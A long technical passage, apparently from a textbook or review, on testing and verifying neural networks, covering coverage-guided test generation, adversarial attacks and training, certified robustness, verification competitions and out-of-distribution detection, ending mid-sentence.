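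- *strong neuron activation coverage*, which counts only the neurons pushed above their range;
- *top-k neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test;
- *top-k neuron patterns*, the number of different combinations of most-active neurons across the layers.

Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial examples to 10,000 ordinary test images of digits. For one network and one attack method, this raised neuron boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that tests with higher coverage may be more likely to expose defects. However, the combined set was also twice as large, and adding tests of any kind can raise coverage. On a large photograph classifier, 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 patterns, so nearly every image counted as new and the pattern criterion was little help in choosing between them.

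In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) objected that such counts give little information about any single input. They proposed measuring how far an input's activation trace, the list of neuron outputs it produces, lies from the traces of the training data. A good set of tests should range from familiar inputs to quite surprising ones.

One version estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new trace. If f(x) is this density, the surprise is −log f(x), which grows as similar training examples become rarer. The other version is for classifiers and divides one distance by another:

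DSA(x) = distₐ / dist_b.

Here distₐ is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace that received the same answer from the network, and dist_b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace that received a different answer.

Suppose the first three rows of the sensor table were the network's training data. The network answered "no alarm" for the failing input, and the third row is the only training example with that answer. The distance between their traces is √(0.2² + 0.7² + 0.7²), or 1.01. The nearest example to the third row with the opposite answer is the first row, 0.86 away, so the surprise is 1.01 / 0.86 = 1.17. For readings of 0.3 and 0.2, which the network handles correctly, the surprise is only 0.23.

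Surprise has no upper limit, and a very surprising input may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals. Kim and colleagues therefore set a maximum, divide the range below it into equal segments and measure the share of segments that contain at least one test input.

They also used surprise scores to detect adversarial examples. The best detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 on handwritten digits and 0.945 on small colour photographs. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial example above a random ordinary image. Retraining networks on adversarial examples chosen to cover a wide range of surprise improved accuracy on such examples by up to 77.5%. These results concern deliberate attacks, and Zhang and colleagues noted in 2019 that the relation between surprise and natural errors still needed study.

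### Searching with gradients

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to look for disagreements and raise neuron coverage at the same time. It starts with an unlabelled image, called a seed, on which all the networks agree. It picks one network, j, and one neuron, n, that no test has yet activated. It then changes the image x to increase

Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x).

Fₖ(x) is network k's confidence in the original label, and the sum covers every network except j. A higher total means that the other networks remain confident in that label while network j becomes less confident in it. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of the inactive neuron, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three aims.

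DeepXplore's search uses gradients, as training does, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. At each step it calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, then moves the image in the direction that increases it, until the networks disagree. Rules keep the changes plausible. The search must brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount to imitate different lighting, and may only darken small patches to imitate dirt on a lens.

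DeepXplore started from 2,000 seeds for each of the 15 networks and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network that caused disagreement. It needed about a second per input on a laptop. In one case, slightly darkening a road image made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. In another, a malware detector accepted a malicious PDF file after changes that included raising the file's number of actions from 0 to 21.

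The effect of the coverage term was mixed. In one trial on handwritten digits, including it raised the average difference between the generated images and their seeds, summed over pixels, from 238 to 283. But the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776, and neuron coverage rose only from 69.4% to 70.6%. Pei and colleagues prefer the more varied set because many disagreements may have the same cause. However, larger pixel differences don't show that the images expose more separate faults.

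### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Gradients are no use for changes that the tester can't express as a smooth calculation, such as some weather effects. Fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs, avoids the problem. The coverage-guided version repeats a simple loop:

1. Choose a seed from a pool of inputs.
2. Mutate it, for instance by rotating or blurring it.
3. Run the network on the result.
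4. Compare the output with the oracle, and report any failure.
5. Add the new input to the pool if it raises coverage, and otherwise discard it.

The loop ends when coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out. The fuzzer can mutate any input in the pool again, so small changes can add up to larger ones.

In the sensor example, adding the same amount to both readings shouldn't change the answer, which can serve as a metamorphic relation. Suppose the fuzzer starts with only the seed (0.5, 0.2), which correctly raises an alarm and activates h₁ and h₄. Adding 0.1 to both readings gives (0.6, 0.3), which also raises an alarm and activates the same neurons, so the fuzzer discards it. Adding 0.4 to the seed gives (0.9, 0.6), which activates h₃ for the first time and raises coverage from 50% to 75%. The score is now only 0.05 and the alarm is gone, so the fuzzer has found a failure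 without being given the right answer for either input.

DeepTest uses a similar loop for networks that steer cars. It applies two randomly chosen changes at a time, favours changes that have already raised coverage for that image, and moves on after a set number of unsuccessful attempts. Tian and colleagues began with 100 road images, which activated 46% of the neurons in the image-processing part of a network called Chauffeur. Applying single changes without guidance produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75%. The guided search reached 88% with 254 images. This is good evidence that guidance raises coverage efficiently, but researchers dispute whether higher coverage helps find more faults.

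They tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online education company. With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures:

| Kind of change | Failures |
|---|---|
| Fog | 4,448 |
| Guided combinations | 820 |
| Rain | 741 |
| Single simple changes | 330 |

The researchers examined the reported failures by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. A single network, Rambo, produced 4,112 of the failures in fog, so the total is less general than it looks. The count also depends partly on the tolerance, λ. Doubling λ to 10 still left 2,801 fog failures across the three networks, so many of the errors were very large.

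Retraining a third network, Epoch, on some of the foggy and rainy images cut its mean squared error on other foggy images from 0.18 to 0.10. Its error on the original images also fell slightly. The fog and rain came from Photoshop filters, and whether errors on such images predict failures on real roads is a separate question.

### The tools in 2025

Coverage-guided testing has since become a field of its own. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies from a search covering October 2017 to April 2025. Researchers now use coverage to choose which inputs to label, as well as to generate inputs and judge whether a test set is thorough enough. A city with a million unlabelled roadside photographs, for example, could pay people to label the thousand that add most to coverage. The open problems listed in the review include how coverage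 relates to the aims of testing and the lack of standard evaluations.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools on the same networks and images. DeepHunter is a coverage-guided fuzzer that limits how much it changes each image. DeepFault finds neurons linked to wrong answers and alters images to activate them more strongly. The other two use generative models, which are networks that learn to produce data. AdvGAN produces small changes that cause wrong answers, while SinVAD searches among new images that resemble the training data.

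The researchers used three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). From each they took 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. They then measured the share of these for which a tool produced at least one version that the network got wrong:

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Seconds per ImageNet image |
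|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 72.0% | 34.0% | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% | 743 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 60 |
| SinVAD | 89.0% | 52.3% | 100.0% | 540 |

No tool was best throughout, and success on digits did not reliably predict success on photographs. SinVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is an artefact. Its generative model didn't work well on the larger photographs and produced invalid images, some of them plain black. A black image has no correct label, but the measure counted a failure whenever the network's label for a generated image differed from the label of the original photograph.

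Tools that caused more failures generally made less natural images. Mzoughi and colleagues measured naturalness by how different each generated image looked from its original, with 0 meaning identical. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault caused the most failures and had the worst score, 0.61, compared with 0.23 for DeepHunter. DeepHunter's images were also the closest to the originals on ImageNet, but only 2.3% of them caused a failure. It took 18 minutes for each original photograph there, so testing 1,000 of them one after another would take twelve and a half days.

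## The case for measuring and proving worst-case behaviour

A test generator that finds no failures shows only that one search, with one set of changes and limited computing, found none. Even a correct answer guarantees little about nearby inputs. The small sensor network described earlier should raise an alarm when its two readings differ by more than 0.2, and with readings of 0.9 and 0.4 it does. If each reading moves by 0.1, to 0.8 and 0.5, they still differ by 0.3. But the score is now 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, below the threshold of 0.2, so the network raises no alarm.

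Many machine learning researchers want trust in a system to depend on its worst-case behaviour. They state which changes to an input the system must withstand, then either search for the most damaging one or prove that none of them alters the answer. DeepMind points out that where a single mistake can have large consequences, even a very small chance of failure is unacceptable. Its researchers also searched for the situations in which agents trained by reinforcement learning do worst, and found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to uncover. Agents that matched people on average at a 3D navigation task still failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes.

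### The strongest attack within a limit

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formal definition of an adversarial example. Suppose a network correctly gives an image x the label c. Another valid image z is an adversarial example if

label(z) ≠ c and d(x, z) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between the images and ε is the perturbation limit. The most common distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. With a limit of 8/255, an attacker can change every value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, or about 3%. A limit this small is meant to ensure that the right answer stays the same, since nobody would mistake a bus for a car after such a change.

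In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe the strongest attack as the solution to

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S.

L is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, and S is the set of allowed changes. As in DeepXplore's search, the weights stay fixed and only the input changes.

Nobody can try every δ. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and even if each could only go up, go down or stay put, there would be 3³⁰⁷² possible changes. Attackers use projected gradient descent (PGD) instead, which works as follows:

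1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate how a small change to each input value would affect the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than ε from where it began, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the computing budget runs out.

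As a formula, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇L)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and Π is the projection.

In the sensor network example, the readings are 0.9 and 0.4, the limit is 0.1 and the step is 0.06. To suppress the alarm, the attacker must lower the score by lowering the first reading and raising the second. The first step gives 0.84 and 0.46, with a score of 0.23, so the alarm still goes off. The second gives 0.78 and 0.52, which is outside the limit, so the projection moves the readings back to 0.80 and 0.50. The score is now 0.15, and the attack succeeds. Random changes within the same limit would succeed only about once in 24 attempts.

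### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of examples, the program first runs PGD to find a damaging version of every image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

min over θ of the average of [max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S],

with the average taken over the training distribution. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change can fool the network on it.

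That guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, and PGD may stop at a lower one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues attacked single images from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly, and their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% correctly. Networks needed considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

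*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an error that PGD missed. PGD was run for 200 steps from each of ten random starts on an image of an eight, and the network still labelled the worst result "eight". An exhaustive search within the same limit on changes to the image found a version that the network labelled "two".

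### Why early defences looked strong

PGD relies on informative gradients, and a defence can make the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of ten levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. A slightly larger change can still push pixels to the next level and change the predicted label.

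*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, describes three ways defences obscure gradients. Some include a step like rounding, for which the gradient is missing or wrong. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs each time the attacker calculates it. A third group passes the input through a network many times, one after another, which can make the gradient extremely small or large. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on such effects. The paper also introduced ways around all three.

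A network can also block gradient-based attacks by accident. The usual loss depends on the probability the network gives to the right label. If the values in the last layer are very large, the computer rounds this probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was rounded to 0 at almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the last layer's values by a constant doesn't change the predicted labels, but it made the attack work.

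They proposed a loss that doesn't depend on this scale:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the last layer's value for the right label, z_other is the highest value for any wrong label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest values overall. If the right label has a value of 10 and the next two highest values are 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all three values by 100 gives the same result. The loss is positive only when the network's answer is wrong.

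Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into a standard suite called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, one using the ordinary loss and the other a form of DLR. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 changes per image without using gradients, so obscured gradients don't stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and every attack fails.

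AutoAttack needs no tuning for each new defence, which removes one way for researchers to test their own work too weakly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 networks. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than a final one.

### Robust accuracy in 2026 and what it costs

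AutoAttack is still the standard tool on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. The leaderboard also records any lower figure that a stronger attack has produced. These are three of its results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, as they stood in April 2026:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
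| Best on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best network dates from 2024, and its developers trained it with an extra 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The network is a large improvement on the one from 2017, but an attacker who can change each pixel value by 3% can still make it misclassify at least a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is only 42.66%.

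These figures may also be too high. A network called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but an attack adapted to its design reduced the figure to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because someone may find a stronger attack (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). Each measurement also applies to only one kind of limit on how far an input may be changed. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests networks under three distance measures, since a good score under one can hide failures under another.

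Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why the problem has lasted more than a decade. They studied all the images that a standard network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat", most of which look like noise to a person. On CIFAR-10, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas natural images of a class vary in only about 20. A set with so many dimensions passes close to every image, including photographs of dogs and aeroplanes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, as the explanation predicts, but this doesn't establish that reducing the dimension would by itself make a network robust.

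Robust networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones and found that papers on robustness rarely report this difference. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Some of the matches were approximate, and using only exact ones reduced the CIFAR-100 gap to 14 points.

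The best robust network on the leaderboard makes about twelve times as many errors on unattacked images as the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard shows a much smaller loss of accuracy, 1.1 points, but its standard network is smaller than the robust one and was trained without the synthetic images. For the roadside classifier, robust training could easily do more harm than good if attacks are rare.

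### Proving bounds on the output

A certificate proves that a network is safe from all the allowed changes, which attacks cannot do. It calculates limits on the network's outputs for the whole set of changes at once. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with the lowest and highest values it could take.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let a be between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a − b is lowest when a is as low and b as high as possible, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both values are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and the neuron's output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1 for every a and b in those ranges.

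These limits become the input ranges for the next layer, and so on to the last layer. If the lowest possible value for "bus" is above the highest possible value for every other label, no allowed change can alter the answer. Gowal and colleagues do the same calculation with the midpoint and half-width of each range, which takes little more time than running the network twice.

The limits are always valid but often too wide. Suppose the next neuron subtracts one copy of ReLU(2a − b) from another, so the true result is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent, so it gives a range from 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6 to 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. Over many layers this excess builds up until the ranges for all the labels overlap. The method then can't certify the image, even if the network is robust there.

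Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by training networks to have narrow ranges. Their loss combines the ordinary loss with a worst-case loss, calculated as if the right label had its lowest possible value and every other label its highest. Training starts with only the ordinary loss and ε at zero, then gradually increases both ε and the weight of the worst-case loss. With ε at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they proved that their network was right on 32% of the test images under every allowed change. The best earlier figure was about 22%.

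Attacks and proofs together can narrow the range in which a network's true robust accuracy lies. RobustBench lists one small network, trained to be verifiable, that is right on 32.64% of images under attack and provably right on 32.24%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures. However, its accuracy without any attack is only 44.73%.

### Certificates from random noise

Interval bounds work poorly on large networks not trained for them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses a method that treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. The robustness guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, rather than to the original network.

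The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed classifier's label can't change within a distance of

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If p_B is unknown, it can be at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Distance here is ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to change one value across its full range, or about 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each.

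Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies "bus". This share could be higher than the true probability, p_A, so the method replaces 0.90 with a lower confidence bound, as *RRISE* (2026) explains. With 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least about 0.87. Since Φ⁻¹(0.87) is 1.13, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.13, or 0.28.

The reason is that a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible network that is consistent with p_A, and showed that after a change of length d it still gives the original label with probability

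Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d / σ).

For a change of length 0.2, this is Φ(1.13 − 0.8), or about 63%, so "bus" remains the most common label. At a length of 0.28, the probability falls to 50% and the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the network.

More samples allow a larger radius, but the gain is slow. Even if all 1,000 copies had received the label "bus", the radius would be only 0.62, and 10,000 unanimous copies would raise it to 0.80. More noise also increases the radius for a given p_A, but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet:

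| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later that year, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the first figure to 56% by attacking the smoothed classifier during training. More recent systems, such as the one in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), first remove much of the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Certification still requires running the network many times for each photograph, which would be difficult for a camera that has to respond immediately.

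### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Other tools are designed to settle the question exactly, by either proving that a property holds or finding an input that violates it. The leading ones improve on interval arithmetic in two ways. They bound each neuron with linear functions of its inputs instead of fixed numbers, so the two identical neurons in the subtraction example would cancel. If the bounds are still too wide, they split the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron's ReLU outputs zero and one where it doesn't, and bound each case separately. The number of cases can double with every split, which is why exact verification can take so long.

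An annual contest called VNN-COMP compares these tools on the same problems. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent.

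The networks ranged from about 100 weights, in artificial problems made to test the verifiers, to 138 million in VGG16, an image classifier. Three tools settled all 186 problems about a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 weights each. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG16, but some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel, so the result doesn't mean that VGG16 is robust in general. The language model BLOOM is more than a thousand times larger than VGG16.

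A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One set of problems used vision transformers with only about 70,000 weights and a perturbation limit of 1/255, and α,β-CROWN settled 123 of the 200 problems within the time allowed. A tool that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200. But the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so this set provides little check on whether a tool's proofs are sound.

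Another set came from networks trained specifically to be certifiable. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the best network had an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and was provably right on 35.49% of test images, compared with the 32% that Gowal and colleagues reported eight years earlier. At the smaller limit of 2/255, the best certified accuracy was 66.04%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 problems unresolved, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

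Verifiers are programs and can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. α,β-CROWN had one such result, while an unfinished tool had 955. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the network in use rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the boundary between two answers can therefore get a different answer depending on the software that runs the network.

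### What a certificate covers

A certificate for the roadside classifier would guarantee that, for one set of weights, every image within a distance ε of one photograph receives the same label as that photograph. With randomised smoothing, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

As with Zhang and colleagues' definition of local robustness, the certified label doesn't have to be right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the example of a useless classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with probability 0.75. Randomised smoothing would certify every image. The original photograph may also already be an adversarial example, in which case the certificate guarantees that small changes to the image won't restore the correct label.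 Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by counting only images whose true labels they know, but those labels aren't available when a camera is in use.

The certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the stated set. Fog, or a small rotation or shift of the camera, can alter many pixels by far more than 3%. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual distance limits are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. They warn that users who hear the word "guaranteed" may drop other security measures. An attacker who can see the certificates can also use them to avoid searching where no attack would be found.

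Certified accuracy is itself an average. If a network is provably right on 35% of test images, we can expect it to be provably right on about 35% of new images from the same source, just as we can expect the roadside classifier to be right on about 98% of new daytime photographs. The proof covers the worst allowed change to each of those test images, but it doesn't show how the network would behave on the worst image the camera might receive.

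## The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs during use

Tests and certificates concern inputs that somebody chose before the system went into use. In use, the roadside classifier will also receive photographs nobody planned for, such as an overturned lorry or a horse in the bus lane. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can't validate a vision system under every condition it will meet, so measures taken before release are often not enough where failures can be catastrophic. It recommends adding a runtime monitor, a component that checks the network during use and rejects outputs that appear unsafe.

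One of their examples is a network that labels every pixel of a street scene but has no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the monitor only has to detect that the image is unlike the training data, without identifying the dog, so that the car can slow down or a person can take over. A backup sensor may help when a camera is faulty, but not here, because the network has no correct label for a dog.

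### A score and a threshold

Nearly all detectors of unfamiliar inputs compute a score S(x) for each input x and flag the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Some scores are high for unfamiliar inputs and others are high for familiar ones. Developers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up in use, so they often set the threshold using familiar inputs, for instance so that 95% of them pass. This fixes the rate of false alarms at 5%, but developers still don't know how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

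Researchers again use AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. Here it is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as less familiar than a random familiar one. Suppose a detector gives three bicycles scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two buses scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The bicycle has the higher score in five of the six possible bicycle-bus pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

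Another common measure is the false positive rate at a fixed detection rate. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and reports the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake. Many other papers instead set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Researchers call both figures FPR95, so results from different papers may not be comparable.

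### Scores from the last layer

The simplest score is the network's confidence in its own answer. A function called softmax turns the last layer's values, fᵢ, into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging inputs with a low maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class.

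Suppose a small version of the roadside classifier has only three classes. It receives a photograph of a bus and one of a bicycle, for which it has no class, and its last layer gives these values:

| Photograph | Car | Bus | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 4 | 9 | −1 |
| Bicycle | −1 | −1 | 5 |

The maximum softmax probability is 0.993 for the bus, which the network classifies correctly, and 0.995 for the bicycle, which it classifies as a motorcycle. Because the bicycle scores higher, no threshold on this score could flag it without also flagging the bus.

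Such confidence is common. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But it was usually more confident in real digits, so its confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. The probabilities were misleading as estimates of how likely the network was to be right, but they ranked familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones fairly well.

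ODIN, the method that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes the calculation in two ways. It divides the last layer's values by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / T).

At T = 10, the bus scores 0.506 and the bicycle 0.477, which is the right order. At T = 1, almost any clear lead over the other labels gives a probability near 1. At a higher temperature, the score depends on the size of the lead over every label, and the bus leads "motorcycle" by 10.

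ODIN also nudges the image before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ log S(x; T)).

This resembles a step of the PGD attack, except that it makes the network more confident in its answer. The nudge tends to affect familiar images more. If it raised the bus's top value by 1 and the bicycle's by only 0.3, their scores would become 0.531 and 0.484, and the gap between them would grow from 0.030 to 0.047.

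Liang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on pieces of ImageNet photographs, with the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images. ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images that also passed from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a network of a different design, the share fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset in the test, but a developer who had 1,000 photographs of bicycles would probably add a bicycle class to the network instead.

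Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, looked for a score that needs no such tuning. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ),

and it tends to be lower for familiar inputs. Researchers usually report −E, which is close to the largest value in the last layer. It is 9.01 for the bus and 5.00 for the bicycle, a much clearer difference than softmax gave. Softmax depends only on the differences between the values, so adding 4 to all three of the bicycle's values would leave its probabilities unchanged. The energy score keeps the information about their overall size.

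In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but −E was 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number. Across six unfamiliar datasets, the energy score cut the average share of unfamiliar images that passed at one threshold from 51% to 33%. However, the average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the datasets.

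### Distance from the training data

A network can be confident about any input that lies far from the boundary between two classes, even if no training example was anywhere near it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured how far an input's neuron outputs are from those of the training data. Let a(x) be the list of outputs in the layer before the last, and μ_c the average of these lists over the training examples of class c. Their score is

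M(x) = max over c of −(a(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ_c).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron's output varies within a class and how the outputs vary together. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in neurons whose output usually varies little.

Suppose that layer of the three-class network has only two neurons, whose outputs vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. The average bus is at (10, 3) and the bus in the photograph is at (13, 3.5), so its score is −(3² / 4 + 0.5² / 0.25) = −3.25. The bicycle is at (2, 8) and its nearest class is "motorcycle", whose average is (2, 6), so it scores −(0 + 2² / 0.25) = −16. By ordinary distance, the bicycle would look more familiar than the bus, because it is 2 units from its nearest average and the bus is about 3 from its own. But motorcycles rarely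 differ from their average by 2 in the second neuron's output, whereas a difference of 3 in the first neuron's output is not unusual for a bus.

Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on pictures of house numbers, again with 95% of familiar images accepted as familiar. Maximum softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers, ODIN 87% and the Mahalanobis score 55%. The Mahalanobis score detected 96% only when they also changed the images slightly, as ODIN does, and combined the distances from several layers.

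Surprise adequacy, a testing measure that Kim and colleagues proposed in the same year, relies on the same kind of signal, but testers use it to choose inputs before release. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, a 2020 study with Hyundai, Kim, Feldt and colleagues replaced the original density estimate with a Mahalanobis distance because comparing each input with every training example was too slow. They noted that others had already used this distance to detect OOD inputs. Ranking road images by surprise saved up to half the cost of labelling them, with little loss of accuracy in evaluating the network.

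Detectors may therefore have the same problems as surprise adequacy. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, point to a case in which using a different layer of the same network lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82. They also found that retraining the same network can change the scores considerably, because training involves random choices.

### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

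The scores so far use a network that has only ever learned to tell its own classes apart. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, also trains it on a large, varied collection of other images and teaches it to be unsure about them. The training program minimises

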